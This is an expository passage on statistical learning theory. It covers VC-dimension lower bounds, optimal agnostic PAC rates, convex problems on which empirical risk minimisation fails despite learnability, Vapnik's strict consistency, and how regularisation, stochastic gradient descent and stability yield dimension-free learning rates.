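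This gap alone doesn't give ERM any excess risk, because all classifiers are equally good when the coins are fair. Fitting noise matters only when some labels are better than others. Suppose we bias the coins by about the size of the random fluctuations. ERM then picks the wrong label at a constant fraction of the points, but so does every other learner, because the sample doesn't contain enough information to choose correctly.

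In binary classification, a failure of uniform convergence always implies a hard learning problem. By the upper bound, uniform convergence can be slow only if the VC dimension is large, in which case H shatters a large set of d_VC points. Each example reveals one label at one point and may give the learner no information about the others. The learner therefore faces d_VC separate guessing problems and needs enough data for each.

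### Infinite VC dimension

If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for all distributions, even with error-free labels. For any n, the class H shatters some set of 2n points. Let these points be equally likely, and let fair coin flips determine their labels, as in the error-free lower bound. A sample of n examples misses at least half of the points, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 1/4. A large enough shattered set brings this bound as close to 1/2 as we like.

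Uniform convergence fails on the same set. For any sample, H contains a classifier that labels every sampled point correctly and every other point incorrectly. Its empirical risk is 0, and its population risk is at least 1/2.

Together with the upper bound, this shows that four conditions are equivalent: the class has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds, every ERM rule learns the class, and some learner learns it. The link to uniform convergence requires weak technical conditions to ensure that the relevant probabilities are well defined (Hanneke and Xu, 2025, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*). The equivalence also assumes that there are two labels and that every classifier is defined on every object, although Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, achieves the same sample size for partially defined classifiers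 with a new learner.

"Not learnable" here means that no single sample size works for every distribution. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in a tutorial that some rules, such as nearest-neighbour rules with a suitable number of neighbours, still approach the best possible predictions as the sample grows. But any such rule can do arbitrarily badly on a finite sample.

The worst-case rate can also overstate the excess risk for classes of finite VC dimension. Hanneke and Xu show that, for a fixed distribution, the expected excess risk of every ERM rule falls exponentially in n if the class is finite, and faster than 1/√n if the class is infinite with finite VC dimension. This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(d_VC/n) because the hardest distribution changes with the sample size, with a bias b that shrinks as n grows.

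### When the best classifier is nearly perfect

Error-free labels require order d_VC/ε examples and noisy labels order d_VC/ε², so one would expect intermediate sample sizes when the best classifier makes few errors. Let L* be the lowest population risk in H. The target for the excess risk is

√(L*(d_VC + log(1/δ))/n) + (d_VC + log(1/δ))/n

up to a constant factor. At L* = 0 only the second term remains, and we recover the optimal error-free rate. When L* is a constant, the first term dominates and gives the usual agnostic rate. With d_VC = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.01, and leaving out δ and constants, the two terms add up to about 0.004, while the usual rate is 0.032.

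Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi essentially showed in 1996 that no learner can improve on this target. The first term comes from the case where the biased coins lie in a region of probability 2L* and all labels outside it are predictable. The best error is then close to L*. Only about 2L*n examples fall in the region, so the excess risk inside it is of order √(d_VC/(L*n)). Multiplying this by the region's probability gives an overall excess risk of order √(L*d_VC/n).

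ERM comes close to the target but doesn't reach it. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give its excess risk as at most of order

√(L*(d_VC ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d_VC ln(n/d_VC) + ln(1/δ))/n.

They then prove that every proper learner loses the factor √ln(1/L*) on some class, for L* between about d_VC ln(n/d_VC)/n and a small constant. Their construction needs no label noise, since every label is 1. Each classifier in H assigns 0 to exactly d_VC of about d_VC/L* points. A proper learner must therefore err on d_VC points, and it should choose the least common ones.

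In an example with d_VC = 1, one of 100 points has probability 0.8% and the others have about 1% each. In a sample of 10,000, an ordinary point appears about 100 times, give or take 10. The lowest count among the 99 ordinary points is typically about 76, while the rare point appears about 80 times on average. ERM chooses the point with the lowest count, which is the rare point only about a third of the time. No proper learner does better if the rare point's position is random. The logarithm appears because the rare point's count has to be lower than all 99 others, not just lower than a typical one. An improper learner can label every point 1 and make no errors.

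The extra factor of √ln(1/L*) is small in practice, at only 2.1 when L* = 1%. It is also consistent with ERM being optimal over all distributions. The product L*·ln(1/L*) never exceeds 0.37, so the factor changes only the constant in a guarantee that must hold for every L*.

Hanneke and colleagues also found the first learner to beat ERM in the agnostic case. It looks for two nearly optimal classifiers that often disagree. Wherever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. If each has error 1% and they disagree on 0.4% of objects, they are both wrong on only 0.8%, so the objects on which they agree are easier to classify. The learner sets aside the objects on which they disagree and repeats the search on the rest. Once it finds no such pair, the remaining good classifiers are so similar that ERM can compare them more accurately than usual. It then runs ERM separately on the objects it set aside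 and on those it kept. Its error bound matches the first term of the target, but the second term has an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d_VC), which is about 16,000 when n/d_VC = 1,000.

### A learner that is optimal at every L*

In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues removed this factor with a learner that attains the target at every L*, without knowing L* or δ. The learner starts from a leave-one-out problem, where the task is to predict one hidden label in a sample of n examples from the rest of the sample. Mistakes are counted over all n choices of the hidden label. For error-free labels, the one-inclusion graph algorithm solves this problem using a graph of the labellings that H produces. With noise, the sample's labelling may not be among them, so the graph has to contain all 2ⁿ labellings.

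As before, the direction of each edge determines a prediction, and the number of leave-one-out mistakes is the number of edges that lead away from the true labelling. If the best classifier in H makes ρ mistakes on the sample, we want the number of leave-one-out mistakes to be only slightly larger than ρ. An earlier construction by Long allowed up to 15ρ plus a term in d_VC, which is good enough only when ρ is very small.

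The new proof uses ERM to divide the responsibility for each edge between the two labellings it joins, which differ only at a point p. It runs ERM on the labels of a random half of the sample points, not including p. Both labellings agree on that half, so ERM returns the same classifier for both, and its label for p is right for exactly one of them. Each labelling's share of the edge is the probability that ERM gets p wrong for it, so the two shares add up to 1.

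A labelling's total share reflects how many mistakes ERM makes on points it was not trained on. This is at most ρ plus a term that the chaining bound controls. Mathiasen and colleagues prove such a bound for every subset of the points, which lets them replace a term of order √(d_VC·n) with one of order √(d_VC·ρ). A combinatorial result known as Hall's theorem then turns the shares into actual directions, with at most

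ρ + 120·√(d_VC·ρ) + 7,202·d_VC

edges leading away from any labelling. Dividing by n gives the target rate for the leave-one-out problem.

To obtain a guarantee with high probability, the learner averages the predictions it makes from successively longer portions of the data. It then converts these averages into labels using the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on a fresh block of examples. A majority vote could double the risk, which is harmless when L* = 0 but would make the bound much worse when L* is large.

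The result settles the order of the best excess risk for every L*, but not which method to use in practice. The constant in the bound is 7·10⁸, so for d_VC = 10 and δ = 0.05 the bound is vacuous until n exceeds about nine billion, even if L* = 0. A straightforward implementation would also have to orient the edges of a graph with 2ⁿ vertices.

### Errors without label noise

The best classifier in H can have high error even when no label is random, because the true rule may lie outside H. Learning in this case can be much easier than learning with noisy labels. Suppose H contains only the classifier that labels everything 0 and the one that labels everything 1. Let the point a have label 1 and probability 1/2 + ε, and let the point b have label 0 and probability 1/2 − ε. ERM needs order 1/ε² examples to determine which point is more common. A learner that memorises labels has zero error once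 it has seen both points.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (November 2026) determines how much a learner can gain by remembering the labels in its sample. The gain depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of objects on which two of its classifiers disagree. If K is finite, order K^(1/3)·d_VC^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and terms in δ, and some classes need that many. The learner that achieves this bound runs ERM but repeats the observed label at every point in the sample. For two classifiers that disagree on 1,000 objects, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the paper's bound is about 28,400 examples, compared with 87,600 from the uniform convergence argument for finite classes.

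Memorising labels stops helping when there are so many relevant objects that the sample rarely contains any of them twice. Even if coin flips fixed each object's label in advance, the labels then look like fresh noise to the learner. Every class of infinite diameter therefore still needs at least order log(1/δ)/ε² examples, and for each VC dimension some classes need the full (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε². Intervals on a line and linear classifiers both have infinite diameter, so their sample complexity still scales as 1/ε² without label noise.

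## A convex problem with unseen coordinates

In binary classification, uniform convergence is slow only when every learner is slow, but this is not true of convex problems in general. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gives a convex problem on which some empirical minimisers fail however large the sample is, although other methods learn it easily.

Each example is a pair z = (x, α), where x is a point in the unit ball of R^d and α is a list of d switches, each 0 (off) or 1 (on). The loss of a candidate w is

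f(w, z) = ‖α ∗ (w − x)‖ = √(α₁(w₁ − x₁)² + … + α_d(w_d − x_d)²),

where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. With every switch on, this is the distance from w to x, and the learner's task is to find the centre of a distribution of points. A switch that is off hides that coordinate of the data point, so the learner has to find the centre from points with missing coordinates. The loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in w, because deleting coordinates is a linear operation that never makes a vector longer.

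### Ten examples and 1,024 coordinates

Suppose x is always the origin and an independent fair coin flip sets each switch. The loss of w is then its length after we delete about half of its coordinates at random. The origin has loss 0 on every example, so its population risk is 0.

In a sample of n = 10, the switch of any given coordinate is off in all ten examples with probability 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. We call such a coordinate unseen. With d = 1,024 coordinates there is one unseen coordinate on average, and the probability of at least one is

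1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.632.

A few more coordinates only raise it. In general, the probability is above 0.63 whenever d is at least 2^n.

Suppose coordinate j is unseen, and let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. Every example in the sample deletes the only non-zero entry of e_j, so e_j has empirical risk 0. No loss is negative, so e_j is an empirical minimiser. On a new example, switch j is on with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the population risk of e_j is 1/2. An ERM rule that returns such an e_j whenever some coordinate is unseen has excess risk 1/2 in about 63% of samples. Uniform convergence fails in the same samples, because the empirical and population risks of e_j differ by 1/2.

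The origin is also an empirical minimiser, and it minimises the population risk, so the best-case ERM succeeds. But Feldman points out that for any excess risk below 1/2, the worst-case ERM needs a sample size that grows at least logarithmically with d. Regularised ERM, which adds a penalty on the length of w, needs only about 1/ε² examples in any dimension.

The same coincidence can happen in classification. Let each object be a string of 1,024 bits, and let H contain the classifier that always outputs 0 and, for each position, the classifier that outputs the bit in that position. If every label is 0 and the bits are fair coins, then with probability 0.63 some position has shown only 0s after ten examples. ERM may choose that position's classifier, which has error 1/2. But H has VC dimension 10, so every learner needs on the order of ten examples in the worst case, and ERM does about as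 well as possible. In the convex problem, ERM can fail on samples that are large enough for other learners to succeed.

The example also depends on a loss that involves many coordinates of w at once. In linear prediction, the loss depends on w only through its inner product with a data point's feature vector, which is a single number. If the feature vectors have bounded length, the empirical risks converge uniformly at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension, and ERM works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that most convex problems that come from predicting labels are of this kind. For a reasonable loss to be convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction essentially has to be both convex and concave in w, and therefore linear.

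### Infinitely many coordinates

In the finite version, d must grow with n. With 1,024 coordinates and 20 examples instead of ten, the probability that at least one coordinate is unseen falls below 0.1%. If every coordinate is seen, the origin is the only empirical minimiser.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the number of coordinates be infinite to get a single problem on which empirical risk minimisation can fail at every sample size. The candidates are now the infinite sequences w₁, w₂, … whose squares add up to at most 1, the unit ball of a Hilbert space. The switches are an infinite sequence of fair coin flips. For any sample size n, each coordinate is unseen with probability 2^(−n), independently of the others, so with probability 1 some coordinate j is unseen. The vector e_j again has empirical risk 0 and population risk 1/2.

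For every ε below 1/2, n_ERM and n_UC are therefore both infinite, while n_best is still of order 1/ε². Uniform convergence still fails in a smaller ball, because if the radius is r, the vector r·e_j has empirical risk 0 and population risk r/2 at every sample size.

### A unique minimiser that fails

So far a simple tie-breaking rule would save ERM, at least on this distribution. A rule that returns the shortest empirical minimiser would return the origin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove this way out by adding a small term to the loss that leaves only one minimiser:

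f(w, z) = ‖α ∗ (w − x)‖ + 0.01 · Σᵢ 2^(−i)(wᵢ − 1)².

The new term decreases slightly as each coordinate moves towards 1, with a smaller effect for later coordinates. It is strictly convex, so the empirical risk has a single minimiser ŵ. The Lipschitz constant rises slightly above 1, but rescaling the loss would correct this. Since the weights 2^(−i) add up to 1, the origin now has population risk 0.01.

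We can show that ŵ is bad without finding it exactly, which would be awkward. We first need its length. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues give a short argument for this in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*. Suppose that ŵ were shorter than 1, and take an unseen coordinate j. The first part of the empirical risk does not depend on w_j, and the second part falls as w_j moves towards 1. Since ŵ lies strictly inside the ball, w_j is below 1 and we can increase it a little and stay in the ball. That would lower the empirical risk, which is impossible for a minimiser. So ŵ has length exactly 1.

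Now consider its population risk. The added term is never negative, so we can leave it out:

F(ŵ) ≥ E √(Σᵢ αᵢŵᵢ²) ≥ E Σᵢ αᵢŵᵢ² = ½ · Σᵢ ŵᵢ² = ½.

The second inequality holds because the sum lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum itself. The next step holds because each switch is on half the time. The excess risk of ŵ is therefore at least 0.49, whatever the sample size. Every ERM rule returns ŵ, so choosing a different one would not reduce the excess risk.

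An earlier version needs only finitely many coordinates. Shalev-Shwartz, Srebro and Sridharan (2008), in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, a technical report with the same title as the later paper, took d = 2^n and a ball of radius 3. They added the term

0.1 · ‖1 − α − w‖_p, with p = log₂ d,

where 1 is the vector of all ones and ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of Σᵢ|vᵢ|^p. More than half of all samples leave between one and eight coordinates unseen, and the minimiser is then equal to 1 on each of them. The larger ball makes room for this, since a vector with eight 1s has length √8, or about 2.83. The minimiser has population risk at least 1/2, compared with at most 0.2 for the origin.

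### How much the bad minimiser gains

These constructions prove that ERM can fail on a learnable convex problem, but they are weak evidence about how ERM performs at realistic sizes, partly because they need a dimension exponential in the sample size n. For a sample of 100 to leave some coordinate unseen with probability 0.63, the problem needs 2^100 coordinates, or about 10^30. With a million coordinates, an unseen coordinate is likely only up to about 20 examples, and at 30 its probability is below 0.1%. Feldman later reduced the required dimension to linear in n, though some empirical minimisers still succeed in his construction.

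The other weakness is that the bad minimiser wins by a tiny margin. Take the infinite version with ten examples. Moving a seen coordinate away from 0 costs more than the added term gives back, so ŵ uses only unseen coordinates. In half of all samples, the first 709 coordinates have all been on at least once. The empirical risk of the origin is then above the minimum by less than

0.01 · 2^(−709) < 10^(−215).

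Such a difference is too small to detect in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic. In the finite version from 2008, the margin is much larger, about 0.00004 with ten examples and one unseen coordinate, but it still shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Any method that tolerates a little extra empirical risk may therefore return the origin and succeed. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (2021) notes that the example can't show that gradient descent fails, because gradient descent would reasonably stop at an empirical risk within about 1/√n of the minimum. If gradient descent starts at the origin, its steps along coordinate 710 are proportional to 2^(−710), so it would need an astronomical number of steps to reach ŵ.

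Tolerance alone does not guarantee a good answer, however, because the vectors e_j along unseen coordinates are also near-minimisers. The example shows that exact minimisation can force a bad answer, but leaves open whether near-minimisation can too. Feldman asked in 2016 whether a unique bad minimiser could exist in a dimension proportional to n, and whether its advantage over every good candidate could be noticeable. Burla and Livni answered both questions in 2026 with a construction in which all sufficiently accurate near-minimisers fail.

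### Vapnik's strict consistency

In a related example, ERM succeeds without uniform convergence. This is consistent with Vapnik's theorem that ERM succeeds only if uniform convergence holds, because the theorem uses a stricter definition of success, which excludes the trivial case where one candidate has lower loss than all the others on every example.

Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, wanted conditions that depend on the general richness of the class and not on whether it happens to contain such a candidate. He therefore replaced ordinary consistency, under which the risks of the empirical minimiser approach the lowest population risk, with a stronger requirement. For every number c, discard all candidates with population risk below c. The lowest empirical risk among the remaining candidates must then converge to their lowest population risk:

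min F_S(w) → min F(w), both over all w with F(w) ≥ c,

in probability as n grows. Vapnik calls this non-trivial consistency, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it strict consistency. It excludes the trivial case because, for a suitable c, we discard the dominating candidate and ERM has to cope with the others.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989 that, for bounded risks, strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, which means the largest value of F(w) − F_S(w) over all candidates tends to 0 in probability. The condition is one-sided because it limits only how much better a candidate can look on the sample than it really is.

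One direction of the proof shows how strong a requirement strict consistency is. Suppose that F(w) − F_S(w) is larger than η > 0 for some candidate w. Divide the range of possible risks into finitely many slices of width η/2, and let c be the lower end of the slice that contains F(w). Then F_S(w) is less than F(w) − η, which is at most c − η/2. Among the candidates with population risk at least c, the lowest empirical risk is therefore more than η/2 below the lowest population risk. Under strict consistency, this becomes unlikely for each of the finitely many values of c as the sample grows, so it also becomes unlikely that any candidate has a gap larger than η.

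Vapnik's *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) concluded that any analysis of ERM's convergence must be a worst-case analysis, determined by the candidate with the largest deviation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues test this conclusion by adding ‖w‖²/4 to the original loss, in place of the term that decreases as coordinates approach 1. This makes the loss strongly convex, and they prove that ERM learns every problem with a strongly convex Lipschitz loss, for any distribution.

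Uniform convergence still fails. Let x again be the origin, let the switches be fair coins, and let j be an unseen coordinate. For t between 0 and 1,

F_S(t·e_j) = t²/4 and F(t·e_j) = t/2 + t²/4.

The gap is t/2 at every sample size. A small t gives a vector close to the best candidate, the origin, and the gap there still doesn't shrink as n grows. So ERM succeeds without even local uniform convergence.

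ERM is not strictly consistent here, so the example does not contradict the theorem. For c = 0.1, strict consistency concerns only the candidates with population risk at least 0.1, and it requires their lowest empirical risk to approach 0.1. The vector 0.2·e_j is one of these candidates, since its population risk is 0.11, but its empirical risk is only 0.01. The lowest empirical risk therefore stays at or below 0.01. ERM over the full set is unaffected because it selects the origin, which has empirical risk 0. Strict consistency fails only because its definition requires convergence even after the origin is excluded.

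Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that strict consistency is too strict, and the example supports them, because a definition meant to exclude trivial successes of ERM also excludes this nontrivial one. The origin doesn't dominate the other candidates, as the best candidate does in Vapnik's trivial case. It is best only because we set x = 0. If x were always some other point v of the ball and every switch were on, v would be the best candidate, even with the added ‖w‖²/4. Any point of the ball can therefore be the right answer, and ERM has to find it from the data.

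Without uniform convergence, a near-minimiser of the empirical risk can have a much larger excess risk than the exact minimiser. The vector 0.02·e_j has empirical risk only 0.0001 above the minimum, but its excess risk is 0.0101, about a hundred times as large. In linear prediction with the same added term, a near-minimiser's excess risk is at most twice its extra empirical risk, plus a term of order 1/n for fixed δ. In the problem with unseen coordinates, we have to minimise the empirical risk to within about ε² to guarantee an excess risk of order ε, even when the exact minimiser has zero excess risk.

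## How regularisation and one-pass gradient descent learn convex problems

Two simple methods learn the unseen-coordinate problem, and every other problem with a convex 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball, from about 1/ε² examples in any dimension. Regularised ERM adds a small penalty on the length of w to the empirical risk and minimises the sum. One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one small step per example, and its output may fit the sample badly. The proofs that these methods learn have very little in common.

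### Replacing one example

The proof for regularised ERM starts with losses that are already strongly convex. Suppose that f(w, z) is L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex in w. The empirical risk is then λ-strongly convex too, so it has a single minimiser ŵ, and every other point w of the ball satisfies

F_S(w) ≥ F_S(ŵ) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖².

Now replace one example zᵢ by a fresh draw zᵢ′. Call the new sample S′ and its minimiser ŵ′. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound the distance between the two minimisers by writing F_S(ŵ′) − F_S(ŵ) as a sum of three terms:

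[f(ŵ′, zᵢ) − f(ŵ, zᵢ)]/n + [f(ŵ, zᵢ′) − f(ŵ′, zᵢ′)]/n + [F_S′(ŵ′) − F_S′(ŵ)].

The third term is not positive, because ŵ′ minimises F_S′. Each of the first two is at most L‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖/n, because the loss is L-Lipschitz. Together with the strong convexity inequality at w = ŵ′, this gives

(λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖,

and therefore ‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 4L/(λn). The loss on any example changes by at most L times this distance, or 4L²/(λn). A learner is stable if replacing one example changes its losses only slightly, as here. Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, halve both constants by using the strong convexity of F_S′ as well, which makes the third term at most −(λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖².

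Stability limits how far the population risk of ŵ can exceed its empirical risk. Since ŵ does not depend on zᵢ′, the expected value of f(ŵ, zᵢ′) is E F(ŵ). And since ŵ′ depends on zᵢ′ exactly as ŵ depends on zᵢ, the expected value of f(ŵ′, zᵢ′) is the same as that of f(ŵ, zᵢ), which averages to E F_S(ŵ) over the sample. The two losses on zᵢ′ differ by at most 4L²/(λn), so

E F(ŵ) ≤ E F_S(ŵ) + 4L²/(λn) ≤ F(w⋆) + 4L²/(λn),

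where w⋆ is the best candidate. The last step holds because F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w⋆), and the expected value of F_S(w⋆) is F(w⋆). The dimension does not appear anywhere in this argument.

A general convex loss may have no curvature, so regularised ERM adds some. It minimises F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over the ball. The penalty is the same for every example, so it cancels from the first two terms above, and L is still the Lipschitz constant of the original loss, which is 1. With the smaller constant, the output ŵ_λ satisfies

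E F(ŵ_λ) ≤ F(w⋆) + λ/2 + 2/(λn).

The penalty contributes λ/2 because it pulls the output towards the origin, and the stability bound contributes 2/(λn). At λ = 2/√n the two terms are equal and add up to 2/√n. So 400 examples are enough for an expected excess risk of 0.1, regardless of the number of parameters.

Because excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality turns this bound on its expectation into one that holds with probability 1 − δ but is larger by a factor of 1/δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that a factor of log(1/δ) would be enough. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy that achieves this, with an extra factor of log n.

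### What the penalty does

If coordinate j is unseen, the empirical risk in the original problem does not depend on w_j, and the penalty sets w_j to 0. Regularisation also works when the loss includes the small term that pulls every coordinate towards 1 and makes the bad minimiser unique. For a sample of ten examples in which each of the first 709 coordinates is on at least once, with λ = 2/√10, the exact empirical minimiser has length 1 and the regularised one has length below 10^(−200).

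The penalty adds the same amount, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the empirical and population risks of w, so it does not change the difference between them for any w. This is why uniform convergence still failed after we added ‖w‖²/4 to the unseen-coordinate loss. ERM solved that problem because it was stable.

In more familiar settings, such as support vector machines, theorists treat the penalty as a substitute for a limit on the length of w. The limit restricts the learner to a small set of candidates, on which uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a limit cannot replace the penalty here. Suppose we minimise F_S over the ball of radius r, with r fixed in advance.

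If the data point x is always the origin, the bad minimiser r·e_j along an unseen coordinate still has excess risk r/2, which is small only if r is close to 0. If x is always e₁, every candidate in the smaller ball has w₁ at least 1 − r away from 1. Switch 1 is on half the time, so the excess risk is at least (1 − r)/2, which is small only if r is close to 1. For any r, one of these two excess risks is at least 1/4, however much data we have.

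The same λ works in both cases. With 100 examples and λ = 0.2, the output is the origin when x = 0. When x = e₁, moving w₁ towards 1 lowers the empirical risk at a rate equal to the fraction of examples with switch 1 on, which is about 0.5, while the penalty rises at a rate of at most 0.2. The output is therefore exactly e₁ unless switch 1 is on in fewer than 20 of the 100 examples, which is extremely unlikely. A small penalty has a large effect only in directions where the empirical risk is nearly flat.

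### One step per example

SGD follows the slope of one loss at a time. A convex loss can have kinks, so instead of a gradient the method uses a subgradient, which is any vector g such that

f(u, z) ≥ f(w, z) + ⟨g, u − w⟩ for every u.

For a 1-Lipschitz loss we can take g to have length at most 1. SGD starts at w₁ = 0. At step t it chooses a subgradient g_t of the loss on example z_t at the current point w_t and moves to w_t − ηg_t. If this point lies outside the ball, SGD replaces it with the nearest point in the ball. The result is w_{t+1}. After n steps, SGD outputs the average w̄ of w₁, …, wₙ.

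The proof, which Avetisyan and colleagues give in full, keeps track of the squared distance to a fixed point u of the ball. Moving a point to the nearest point of the ball never takes it further from u, so

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − ηg_t − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ + η².

By the definition of a subgradient, ⟨g_t, w_t − u⟩ is at least f(w_t, z_t) − f(u, z_t). Rearranging gives

f(w_t, z_t) − f(u, z_t) ≤ (‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η) + η/2.

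So whenever w_t does much worse than u on an example, the step brings it closer to u. When we add up these inequalities, all the distances cancel except the first, which is at most 1 because w₁ is the centre of the ball, and the last, which we can drop. The average of the left-hand sides, called the average regret, is then at most 1/(2ηn) + η/2, which equals 1/√n when η = 1/√n.

Nothing in the proof so far requires the examples to be random. Randomness is needed only to get from regret to population risk, and the argument takes one step. The point w_t depends only on the examples before z_t. Since z_t is a fresh draw, the expected value of f(w_t, z_t) is E F(w_t). Setting u = w⋆ and using the convexity of F, we get

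E F(w̄) − F(w⋆) ≤ (1/n)·Σ_t E[F(w_t) − F(w⋆)] ≤ 1/√n.

One-pass gradient descent needs 100 examples and 100 gradient steps to reach an expected excess risk of 0.1. The rate goes back to Nemirovski and Yudin's 1983 work. Avetisyan and colleagues also show that, with steps of size 2/√n, the excess risk is at most (2/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) with probability 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.07.

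In the original unseen-coordinate problem, SGD can always use a subgradient with no component along an unseen coordinate. This is the usual choice, and it leaves that coordinate at its starting value of 0, which is also the value the penalty would give it.

### Why no learner needs fewer

No learner can achieve a better rate than 1/√n, even in one dimension. Let the candidates w be the numbers from −1 to 1, let each example z be either 1 or −1, and let the loss be |w − z|. Suppose one of the two values, v, is slightly more common, with probability (1 + b)/2. The population risk of w is then 1 − bvw, so the best candidate is v and the excess risk of w is b(1 − vw). An output with the wrong sign therefore has excess risk at least b.

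The learner's task reduces to identifying v from n flips of a biased coin. Levy and Duchi (2019) analyse this problem in *Necessary and Sufficient Geometries for Gradient Methods* using Le Cam's method, which measures how much the probability of any event can differ between the two possible coins. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference over n flips is at most b·√(3n/2), which equals 1/2 when b = 1/√(6n). For this b, if v is equally likely to be 1 or −1, any method of guessing v is wrong with probability at least 1/4.

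So if δ is below 1/4, no learner can guarantee excess risk below 1/√(6n), and reaching ε takes at least 1/(6ε²) examples. The same problem exists in any dimension d, because the loss can ignore all coordinates but one. Together with the upper bounds, this shows that n_best is of order 1/ε² for fixed δ. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that some lower bounds in convex optimisation apply only to learners that see gradients rather than whole loss functions. The lower bound from the coin problem has no such restriction, because each example is a single coin flip, which the learner sees in full.

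In binary classification, d_VC independent coins made the problem d_VC times harder. Levy and Duchi also analyse a convex problem with d coins, where the dimension cancels. Each example z records one flip of a randomly chosen coin j as the vector e_j or −e_j. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, up to the choice of sign. If each coin has bias b and vⱼ is the favoured sign of coin j, the population risk of w is −(b/d)⟨w, v⟩.

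The learner sees each coin about n/d times, so it cannot reliably identify the favoured signs unless b is at least of order √(d/n), as in classification. But w has length at most 1, so each coordinate of the best candidate, v/√d, has size only 1/√d. Its advantage over the origin is therefore b/√d. When b = √(d/n), the advantage is 1/√n for every d up to n.

### Stability as the condition for learnability

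Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the idea of stability to every learning problem with a bounded loss, convex or not. They call a problem learnable if some rule's expected excess risk tends to 0 as n grows, at a rate that holds for all distributions. Their theorem concerns two properties of a learning rule A.

- A is an **asymptotic empirical risk minimiser** (AERM) if its expected empirical risk exceeds the minimum by an amount that tends to 0, at a rate that holds for all distributions.
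- A is **stable** if, for every sample S, every choice of replacements and every test example z, the average of |f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − f(A(S), z)| over i = 1, …, n is at most a bound that tends to 0. Here S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample S with its i-th example replaced.

The theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if some rule has both properties. If a rule has both, the argument for ŵ also applies to it. On average, its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by no more than the stability bound, and its empirical risk is close to the minimum, which is at most the empirical risk of the best candidate.

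The other direction starts from an arbitrary learner A, which may be neither stable nor an AERM, and constructs a rule with both properties. The new rule runs A on the first √n examples and ignores the rest. It still learns, though more slowly. It is stable because replacing an ignored example does not change its output. If losses lie between −B and B, at most √n of the n replacements affect the output, and each changes the loss by at most 2B, so the average change is at most 2B/√n.

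Showing that the new rule is an AERM is harder. The ignored examples act as a test set, so the empirical risk of the rule's output is close to its population risk, which is close to the lowest possible. But some other candidate might still have a much lower empirical risk. The proof rules this out by treating the sample S as a distribution and running A on n^(1/4) examples drawn from S at random, with replacement. A learns every distribution, including this one, so the empirical risk of its output on S is close to the minimum.

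For n = 10,000 there are ten draws, which include a repeat with probability below 0.5%. Without repeats, they are ten draws from D, independent of the other 9,990 examples. The empirical risk of A's output is then close to its population risk, which is at least the lowest in the class. The minimum empirical risk therefore cannot be far below the lowest population risk.

This last fact holds in every learnable problem, including those where ERM fails. In the unseen-coordinate problem, the bad minimiser e_j has empirical risk 0, and the lowest possible population risk is also 0. ERM therefore estimates the lowest population risk accurately but returns a candidate whose own population risk is higher.

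In a learnable binary classification problem, every AERM learns. In general, we have to choose one that is stable, and the theorem does not tell us how to find a good one. The rule from the proof uses data very inefficiently. Applied to SGD, it would worsen the rate from 1/√n to n^(−1/4).

The theorem also allows for learners that have neither property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which the candidates are the finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1. A set has loss 1 on the numbers it contains and 0 on all others, so the empty set is always best. Their rule outputs the empty set if some number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise outputs the sample itself. Under a continuous distribution there are no repeats, so the rule outputs the sample, which has the worst possible empirical risk, 1. Its population risk is 0 because a fresh number almost never belongs to it. Under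 a discrete distribution, a large sample without repeats is likely only if the sampled numbers have little total probability, so the rule learns here too. SGD can behave in much the same way.

### How closely the two methods fit the sample

Regularised ERM nearly minimises the empirical risk. The penalty is at most λ/2 on the unit ball, so the empirical risk of ŵ_λ is within λ/2 of the minimum. With λ = 2/√n, regularised ERM is an ε-ERM with ε = 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000.

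This applies to the exact minimiser of the penalised risk, but a computer finds only an approximate one. If a point's penalised risk is within a of the minimum, strong convexity places the point within √(2a/λ) of ŵ_λ, so its population risk may be higher by up to that distance. For an excess risk of order ε, we need λ of order ε and therefore a of order ε³. Avetisyan and colleagues prove that a = ε³/128 is small enough, with a sample of order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, this value of a is about 0.000008.

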